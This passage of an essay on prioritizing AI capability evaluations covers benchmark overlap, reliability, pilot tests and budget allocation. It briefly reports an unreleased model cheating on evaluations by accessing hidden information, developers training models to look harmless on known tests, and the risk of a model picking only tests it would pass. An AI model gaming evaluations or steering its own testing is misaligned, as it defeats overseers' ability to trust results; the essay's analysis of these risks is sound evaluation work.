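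The models in this experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for large models working as agents. If it does, the right measure of overlap depends on who will use the model. A company that uses a model without further training needs to know its actual strengths, which vary from test to test. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it for a particular purpose, so its general ability may be a better guide to what it could do after training.

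Averages can hide the same unevenness within a single benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces a measure called harmony, which is high when a model does about equally well on all of a benchmark's topics and no topic dominates. The paper applies it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs physics, chemistry and geography.

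Suppose 80% of a science test is about biology. A model that scores 90% on biology and 50% on everything else gets 82% overall, and beats a model that scores 80% on every topic. A team that used this test to choose a model for physics would pick the wrong one. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were too similar to each other, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low harmony but stayed stable on those with high harmony. Checking for overlap inside a benchmark can therefore be as useful as checking for overlap between benchmarks.

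### Why the index is a weaker guide to the best models

Correlations are higher when the models differ widely in ability. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for some of the high correlations it found. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so even quite different tests will rank them in the same order.

For example, suppose differences in general ability among all models from the past few years spread their scores on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each model's particular strengths and weaknesses also move its score by a typical 4 points. General ability then explains 100 / (100 + 16), or 86%, of the variance. Among today's best models, general ability might vary by only 2 points, so it would explain 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%, and particular strengths and weaknesses would explain the other 80%. The same test would be nearly redundant for tracking long-term progress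 but very informative for choosing between the best models.

Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that in 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable led by 167 to 164. A company that used the general index to choose a coding model would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

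Epoch AI has also compared the index with how models perform on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the standards they apply to employees. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, consistent with their similar index scores.

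The next month's results were very different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that now led the index. The two were roughly tied on the index, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

The index did not show this difference even though it includes tests of professional work such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation, so the gap might be smaller or reversed elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, in which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. Fable's score excluded nine of the 122 tasks.

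*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked Astra first on a benchmark of professional tasks, but found it weak at software engineering. These results don't settle which model is better at "real work", but they make it hard to argue that another such test would be redundant, at least for someone choosing between these two models.

### Why low correlation is not enough

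A team that chooses the tests that correlate least with existing ones may get noise instead of new information. A test that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero with every other test. By the formula, the existing tests would leave about 100% of its variance unexplained, and all of that variance would be noise.

To separate noise from new information, a team can write two versions of a test with different tasks and give both to the same models. The correlation between the two versions is the test's reliability, which is the share of the variance that is not noise. The share that is both repeatable and new is then:

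new information = reliability − r²

The table applies this to four imaginary tests.

| Test | Correlation with the index | Reliability | Share left after prediction | Noise | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, many tasks | 0.90 | 0.95 | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Coding, few tasks | 0.90 | 0.83 | 19% | 17% | 2% |
| Laboratory planning | 0.60 | 0.90 | 64% | 10% | 54% |
| Coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

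The two coding tests overlap equally with the index, but the smaller one adds almost no new information because most of the variation in its scores that the index doesn't explain is noise. Adding tasks would make it more reliable, but would probably also raise its correlation with the index.

New information from an evaluation may be repeatable but not about capability, since it could reflect consistent differences in how often models refuse questions. The team also needs a reason to care about the result. A test of how well models recite train timetables might be useless even if it is reliable and unlike any other benchmark.

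### The case against equal effort

Overlap is a strong argument against dividing resources equally. Suppose a team lists ten capabilities, and scores on six of them each correlate at 0.95 with a general index. The index leaves about 10% of the variance in each of those six unexplained, and some of that is noise. An equal split would put 60% of the budget into them. The team would learn more by predicting those six from the index and spending most of the money on the other four.

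The way a team names and divides capabilities can make the problem worse. If coding is one of ten items, an equal split gives it 10% of the budget. If the team divides it into debugging, testing, code review and data analysis, the list grows to 13 items and coding gets 4/13 of the budget, or 31%. An equal split is therefore not neutral, since coding's share grew without any change in the models or the risks.

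Kan and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to spreading coverage evenly for a different reason. They argue that AI affects some parts of the economy much more than others and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models, so people tracking those models should test them where they will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

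Even with this narrower list, GDPx has only 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field. If two models each pass about half the tasks in a field of that size, their scores must differ by about 32 points to equal 1.96 standard errors. Comparing the models task by task and repeating the runs would reduce that figure, but a team that needs a precise answer in one field would need more tasks there.

### The case for broad coverage

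The best argument for broad coverage is that AI ability is uneven in ways that are hard to predict. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as close to general intelligence but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe and harder to find with a test designed around the weaknesses of earlier models.

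Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a specialised model may have a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. A regulator that tested for biological risks only in models with a high ECI could miss a smaller model trained specifically for biology.

Predictions from the index are also reliable only if new models resemble old ones. A correlation measured on past models may not hold when developers change how they train, just as judging ability from transcripts worked poorly on the first reasoning models. A team that has stopped testing a capability because the index predicted it well can't tell when the prediction fails. A high correlation therefore justifies testing a capability less often, as long as the team still tests it occasionally.

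Priorities also reflect the backgrounds of the people who set them. SemiAnalysis is best known for its analysis of the chip industry, and its list includes chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. These may well be among the fields where AI will matter most, but its staff and readers also know them well. Programmers may likewise find it easier to imagine dangers that involve software. Splitting resources equally across a list would reduce this bias only if outsiders wrote the list, because a team's own list already contains the bias.

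Finally, broad coverage is harder to game. A developer that knows evaluators will test only three capabilities can train its model to do well, or to look harmless, on those three. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that differences in how much models have practiced for a test already affect rankings a great deal, whether or not developers intend this.

A team can get some of this protection without testing everything. Suppose a model has a hidden problem in one of 20 areas, and evaluators can test only five. If the developer knows which five in advance, it can keep the problem out of them. If the evaluators choose at random after the developer has finished training, they have a 25% chance of finding it. They still need tests ready for all 20 areas, so this only reduces the work of running tests.

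These arguments are a reason to look at every capability on the list, and at some that are not on it, but not to devote the same resources to each. Twenty tasks may be enough to notice that a model is unexpectedly good at something, while a decision about safeguards may require hundreds.

### Shallow probes and deep tests

One compromise is to run a small probe of every capability and build deep tests for only a few. Suppose each probe has ten tasks, and the index predicts that a new model will pass 10% of them. The team investigates if the model passes at least four. The team will investigate about 1% of the time if the prediction is right, and 83% of the time if the model's true success rate is 50%.

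Probes are much worse at finding smaller surprises. If the true success rate is 25%, the same probe will catch the surprise only 22% of the time. With 20 probes, there is also about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every prediction is right. That is acceptable if the team responds to an alarm by running another 50 tasks, but not if it delays a release without further testing.

A bigger problem is that the cheapest tasks to build, which tend to have clear instructions and answers a program can check, may be the wrong kind. In the October test of Epoch AI's own work, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced none. It then reported these failures as a key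 finding about the models' abilities.

A probe of short questions would probably not reveal that kind of mistake. Its results could closely match the index on every capability and give the team false confidence that the index had missed nothing. At least a few of the probes should therefore involve open-ended work that a person grades. A team can reduce the effort by using tasks from its own work, as Epoch AI did, because the staff already know what a good result looks like.

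The team then needs a rule for when to test a capability more thoroughly. One good reason is a probe result far from what the index predicted. Another is a predicted score so close to a threshold that a small error could change the decision. If neither applies, the capability needs only an occasional probe, however important it sounds, until a new model or threshold changes the prediction or the decision.

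## How evaluation teams set priorities

Before a team builds an evaluation, it needs to know whether the result could change a decision, whether today's models can do some but not all of the work being tested, and whether an existing test already provides the same information. Researchers, a government institute and a funder have published advice on choosing evaluations, but most of it covers only some of these questions.

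### Published ways of choosing

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the evaluation will inform. Once a team knows who will use the result, it describes who might cause harm and how, then identifies the abilities that the harm depends on. An ability counts as critical if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, covers the hardest part of their work or lets them operate on a much larger scale. Finally, the team sets the numerical level at which each critical ability becomes dangerous.

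In Gekker and colleagues' example of attacks on critical infrastructure, the official is worried about programmers who work at the sites. These insiders can already program and know something about the systems, so the team can leave out general programming and the ability to research a target from outside. It should test whether a model can help an insider move from one computer to another inside the network. Gekker and colleagues suggest treating this ability as dangerous when the model's code spreads and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

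The threshold also determines how many tasks the team needs to build. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 10%, the team has to see it fail 29 independent tasks in a row. If the team can build only ten tasks, it knows in advance that it can't rule out a higher success rate with that confidence.

This method removes irrelevant capabilities but doesn't rank the ones that remain. Gekker and colleagues recognise that teams with limited resources must choose between a few good evaluations and many weaker ones, but they let each team decide the balance. They also advise teams to estimate how long an evaluation suite will stay relevant. They leave experimental testing of their guidelines to future work.

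*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK AI Security Institute chose which areas of risk to evaluate. The institute looked for areas where the potential harm was greatest, where a government has special expertise, such as national security, and where others were not already doing the work. It chose four: the misuse of AI in chemistry, biology and hacking; the effects of AI on people and society; systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. The institute gave no weights to its three criteria, so another team could apply them and choose different areas.

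The institute also planned to adjust its effort based on early results. Automated tests cover many areas and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a model is ahead of earlier ones in a worrying area, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as finding better ways to elicit the ability. If there is a large jump or a worrying finding, experts test the model for several weeks, sometimes including a human uplift study.

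The institute described this as its ideal and did not yet know how often the automated tests would miss a danger that deeper testing would find. Another weakness is that only an increase over the previous best model triggers deeper testing. If ten models in a row each improve a little, none may trigger it, even though the total improvement is large. The institute was also working on fixed capability thresholds, which would avoid this problem. But its system only determines which tests to run, so somebody must already have built automated tests for every area.

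Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, listed four capabilities of particular interest in a request for proposals that has since closed: AI research, adapting quickly to unfamiliar opponents and environments, undermining human oversight, and hacking. It would consider other capabilities if applicants could show that a catastrophe depended on them. It preferred tests of a specific dangerous ability to tests of a general skill behind it. For hacking, it preferred tests of the main bottlenecks to tests of hacking in general.

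Coefficient Giving wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Many existing tests can help rule out a danger, but Coefficient Giving wanted results strong enough to show that a model could cause serious harm. Asking for difficult tasks was reasonable because the best models had gone from under 2% to 25% on FrontierMath, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of five categories on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Coefficient Giving had funded LAB-Bench in an earlier round, and the British and American government institutes had used it to test models before release.

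The drawback is that every current model may score zero on such a test. Coefficient Giving listed partial or continuous scoring as desirable but did not require it, so it could have funded a benchmark that shows no progress until a model is already dangerous. It also said little about how to divide money among the four capabilities.

The Benchmark Health Index (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, scoring existing benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much headroom they have left and how widely people use them. A popular coding benchmark could score well without helping anyone decide about safeguards, while a hard new test that no model passes could score badly even if it met Coefficient Giving's criteria. Wide use makes a benchmark convenient for comparing models, but it also gives developers a reason to train towards it. The index can only score benchmarks that already have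 results, so it can't help a team choose what to build.

A team should also ask whether it is the right one to build the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare four arrangements in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*: governments build evaluations themselves, work with contractors, give grants to outside groups, or leave the work to AI companies. They propose nine criteria and a two-step process for finding developers that are both capable and suitable. A company may know most about its own models but has a conflict of interest when it assesses them, while an outside group is more independent but may lack the necessary information or skills. They assume someone has already decided that the evaluation is worth having.

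### A procedure for choosing

A team can combine these methods into a single procedure. The team first names the decision, who will make it and when. For example, "In March, the head of security will decide whether the next model needs stricter filters" is specific enough to rule out any evaluation that won't be ready by March, while "How good are models at hacking?" is too vague. The team then makes a rough estimate of the value of information, which sets an upper limit on what it should spend.

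Teams next list candidate capabilities and decide how broadly to define each one. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a team lists "AI research" as one capability and tests it with monitoring tasks, the models will appear to have nearly mastered it, whereas most attempts will fail if the team tests it with tasks on writing serving code. The AI Security Institute found similar variation between areas of hacking and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge the others. Teams should therefore split a capability when the decision depends on its parts, but they should not give it a larger share of the budget just because they have split it.

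Someone then looks for existing tests for each candidate and reads the tasks, because a test's name can mislead. For example, several groups have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition, but Gekker and colleagues note that some of these challenges have little to do with security, such as one that involves finding a way through a maze. A day of reading could keep a team from relying on the wrong test or rebuilding a good one.

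A suite can avoid redundant tests and still have some overlap. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap because a capable model may fail one kind of task for an irrelevant reason. Evaluators can use two different tests of movement inside a network to check each result against the other, which is worth the extra resources if a release depends on the result. Another general coding benchmark would not provide this check.

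The team then builds a pilot of about ten tasks for each remaining candidate and runs it on several models, from a weak one to the strongest available. The team uses a range of models to see whether success rises with general ability, which the best model alone can't show. The table gives some possible results for four models.

| Tasks passed out of ten, weakest to strongest model | Likely explanation | What to do next |
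|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 10 | Models can do the work, or the grader is too lenient | Read some of the passes, and build only if a decision about safeguards is still open |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | Models differ in this ability | Compare the results with existing tests, then build if they add something |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | The ability is just coming within reach | Consider building now, so that the suite is ready for the next models |
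| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The tasks are too hard or broken, or elicitation is weak | Ask a person to attempt them, then postpone or repair |
| 6, 2, 7, 3 | Noise, refusals or special training | Repeat the runs and read transcripts before deciding |

Running a pilot costs little compared with building it. The long terminal tasks described earlier averaged $48 an attempt, and at that rate 40 attempts cost about $1,900. Most of the expense is the time people spend writing the tasks and reading the transcripts.

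After the pilot, the team builds the evaluation, postpones it or drops it. A postponed evaluation needs a date or an event that will bring it back, because without one it can easily end up dropped. A new generation of models is one such event, and the AI Security Institute lists others that could make an old result out of date, including new tools, extra training for a particular field, and better agent software from outside developers.

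Before building a suite, the team should also write a rule for when to retire it. For a comparison of models, the rule might be to stop running the full suite once two successive leading models pass 95% of the sound tasks, and to keep ten tasks as controls. For a test that supports a decision about safeguards, the team should stop when no result could change the decision. An estimate of the suite's useful life shows roughly when it might be retired and when to start work on a successor. Writing the rule early helps because people who have spent months on a suite have a reason to keep using it, while a developer may have an incentive to drop it if their model is approaching a threshold.

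### A worked budget

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team is considering evaluations for twelve capabilities and has 120 person-weeks for the year. Person-weeks are a better unit than dollars here because skilled people can be harder to get than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised.

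Splitting 120 weeks equally among 12 capabilities gives each one ten weeks. Suppose the finished evaluations show that models have mastered five of the capabilities and fail completely at three, and that another evaluation repeats an existing benchmark. Only the remaining three evaluations, which took 30 of the 120 weeks (25%), provide new information about how models compare.

If the team instead spends one week piloting each candidate, the pilots take 12 weeks and leave 108. The table shows one way to use the remaining weeks, assuming the pilots classify every capability correctly.

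| Use of time | Capabilities | Equal split (weeks) | Pilots first (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Models differ, and the test adds something new | 3 | 30 | 66 |
| Solved, but dangerous | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Solved, with no decision at stake | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Impossible today, but important if it changes | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Impossible today, with less at stake | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Repeats an existing benchmark | 1 | 10 | 0 |
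| Reserve for reruns and repairs | – | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 120 | 120 |

The three informative capabilities now get 22 weeks each instead of ten. Setup time stays the same, so the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the total time. If setting up the environment and grader takes four weeks, and each later week produces five tasks, ten weeks produce 30 tasks and 22 weeks produce 90. If two models each pass about half the tasks, the gap between their pass rates that equals 1.96 standard errors falls from 25 percentage points to 15.

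All the models might pass a pilot test of a dangerous capability, such as turning known software flaws into working attacks. The developer may still have to decide whether to restrict access, so the team spends 20 weeks on a human uplift study, which measures how much the models help people carry out these attacks. The team skips the study if the developer has already settled on its strictest safeguards.

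The important capability that current models lack might be running a long laboratory project without human help. The team spends six weeks checking that the tasks are solvable and building a positive control. It then retests each of the four model generations it expects that year, spending one week per generation. If a model passes several tasks, the team can use its reserve for the first extra tasks.

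Including these two exceptions, five of the twelve capabilities could affect a choice. By that standard, the equal split put 50 weeks, or 42% of the budget, into useful evaluations. The 25% figure counts only comparisons between models, so it understates the useful share.

The reserve also covers occasional checks on the seven capabilities that get no full evaluation, to keep coverage broad. If rerunning one pilot takes a day, four rounds of all seven take 28 working days, or a little under six weeks, which leaves about half the reserve for repairs.

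The advantage of pilots doesn't depend on nine of the twelve candidates being poor choices. Let *B* be the budget, *n* the number of candidates, *c* the cost of one pilot and *m* the number of capabilities worth a full evaluation. If the team shares the remaining time equally among those *m*, each gets more than under an equal split when:

(B − nc) / m > B / n

With 120 weeks, twelve candidates and one-week pilots, this holds if *m* is ten or less, so the pilots save more time than they use once they rule out two candidates. If each pilot takes three weeks, they have to rule out four. If all twelve capabilities deserve a full evaluation, one-week pilots use only a tenth of the team's building time, and the team recovers some of that by reusing the pilot tasks.

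### How pilots mislead

This calculation assumed that every pilot was right, but a pilot with only ten tasks can easily be wrong. Suppose a team calls a capability solved when the best model passes at least nine of the ten tasks. A model with a true success rate of 75% still has plenty of room for improvement, but it will pass at least nine about 24% of the time. If all three informative capabilities in the example were at that level, the team would probably call at least one of them solved by mistake. Even a model that fails all ten tasks could have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

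The weaker models on the ladder give some protection, since they will usually fail some tasks if a capability is far from solved. The team can also write ten more tasks when the first results are close to a limit. If the team then requires 18 passes out of 20, the chance of calling a capability solved when the model passes only 75% of the time falls to about 9%. In the example, up to six candidates might need a second batch, which would take at most six weeks and probably less, because the environments already exist.

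Models sometimes pass a task without demonstrating the capability it tests. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. In a pilot of ten tasks, two or three such passes can make a promising candidate for an evaluation look like a solved capability. Someone should therefore read the transcripts. Running four models on ten tasks produces 40 transcripts, which take ten hours to read at 15 minutes each.

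The models in a pilot are also older than the ones the finished evaluation will test. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. On the new version of ExploitBench, OpenAI's scores rose from 5.5% to 39% in one generation. A model with a 5.5% success rate has a 57% chance of failing every task in a ten-task pilot, so a team that tested the older model would probably have concluded that the tasks were impossible for models, just before the test became highly informative.

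A ladder can help with this if the team records when each model came out. Suppose last year's best model passes 10% of the tasks and this year's passes 40%. On the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, the same gain in ability would take next year's best model to 80%. In that case, the team should write harder tasks from the start. The forecast is very rough with only ten tasks. Using 30 tasks and also testing two older models would improve it, but most of the extra work would be writing the 20 additional tasks.

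Forecasts from a ladder are least reliable when no model passes, because there is no trend to extend. Testers can then give the models part of the solution, or score the steps they complete, to see how close they are to passing. This might add a few days to each pilot, so it makes sense mainly for capabilities that would be dangerous if models acquired them.

### The pull towards tasks that are easy to grade

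Pilots also favour capabilities that are easy to grade. A coding task with an automatic grader can give clear results within days. A test of whether a model can choose a good research direction needs experts to judge the answers, and they may disagree. If the team keeps the candidates with the clearest pilot results, it will tend to keep coding and mathematics, even when planning or judgment matters more to the decision.

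The tasks in METR's main suite differ from ordinary work. METR describes them as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that most projects that take people months require collaboration, but none of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR had acknowledged: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgments, few tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes.

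Witkin concludes that the suite provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This is a fair warning against inferring too much ability from the time horizons, but it goes too far for other uses. A developer can still learn a lot from the suite about whether a model can carry out well-specified programming work without help.

A METR study of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI had examined, shows more clearly how large the gap is between automatic grading and expert judgment. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 code changes from five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic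 tests, some for poor style but a meaningful share because the code did not fix the problem.

The same reviewers approved only 68% of the human changes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted the models' results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. The models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to eight. The models' scores also appeared to rise more slowly than under automatic grading, by 9.6 percentage points a year, though the evidence for that was weaker.

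AI developers also prefer checkable work when they train models, which makes the problem worse. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that programs can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere. The evaluations that are easiest to build are therefore likely to saturate first, and a team that chooses them for their ease will have to replace them sooner.

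One remedy is to reserve part of the budget, before any pilot results come in, for capabilities that are hard to grade. In the example, a fifth of the 108 weeks would be about 22, enough for one full evaluation. The reserve should still go to a capability that is relevant to the decision, since being hard to grade doesn't make a test useful.

The pilots for these capabilities also take more time. If two experts each spend an hour on every answer, grading four models on ten tasks takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. The team needs another half-week if it mixes in ten pieces of human work to see how strictly the experts grade. Four such candidates therefore add ten weeks, which reduces the time for full evaluations from 108 weeks to 98.

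Language models can do some of the grading if experts first write out what a good answer contains. The AI Security Institute uses this method for open-ended questions and calibrates the model's marks against human experts' scores. Experts then spend their time writing the marking guide and checking samples. But the method works best when experts can say in advance what a correct answer needs, which they often can't do for work that depends on judgment.

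Sometimes a team can leave the work open-ended and measure only the outcome. *BYOB* describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices for a simulated vending machine business over months of simulated time. A program can count the money at the end. A single run can produce 60 to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a run would cost $600 to $1,000. Testers also can't tell from the final balance why a business failed, so they have to read the transcript to find out. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that an order had arrived, failed to restock and ended up emailing executives about fees.

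### Whether models can make the choice

If choosing evaluations takes a lot of skilled time, a team might ask AI models to do it. In its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tested a closely related ability, designing new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It does not define the bar. If the bar is lower than usefulness, this is compatible with the staff's verdict. For example, a design above the bar might be one that staff would consider improving rather than one they would run. The safest reading is that models have improved but had not yet produced an evaluation that METR wanted.

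This is evidence against handing the whole choice to a model. Designing a useful evaluation requires recognising what is worth measuring, noticing how a model could pass without having the ability, and understanding what the people who use the result need. Choosing between capabilities requires the same judgment. But METR's researchers judged complete designs. A model that can't design a whole evaluation well could still be good at searching for existing tests, writing variations on a task or flagging suspicious transcripts.

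People have to check the work even in these smaller jobs. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot for Epoch AI with too small a budget for answers. A team that trusted a pilot like that could reject a capability because of a mistake in the settings.

Models could still save a lot of staff time on pilots. If they cut the time for each pilot from one week to half a week, the team in the example could test 24 candidates in the same 12 weeks. People would then choose from a longer list, which might include capabilities they would not have thought of. The saving disappears if the models generate mostly poor ideas, because somebody has to read them. If it takes an hour to judge a proposal and one in 50 is useful, staff spend 50 hours for each useful proposal.

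METR's result may not last, given how much models improved in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify, and evaluation design is one of those tasks. A team can check for itself by mixing ten proposals from a model with ten from its staff and asking two people who don't know the source to score them all. If each person spends an hour on each proposal, the scoring takes 40 hours in total, about as long as one pilot. The scores would show whether the model's proposals are worth reading, but the team would have to build some of them to learn whether they were good choices.

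Even a model that does well on this check should not have the final say over tests of its own abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues note that companies face a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, and a model that selects its own tests could create a similar problem. It might propose only tests it is likely to pass, or leave out an ability its developer would want to restrict. A team can reduce this risk by collecting suggestions from several developers' models and having people choose among the suggestions.
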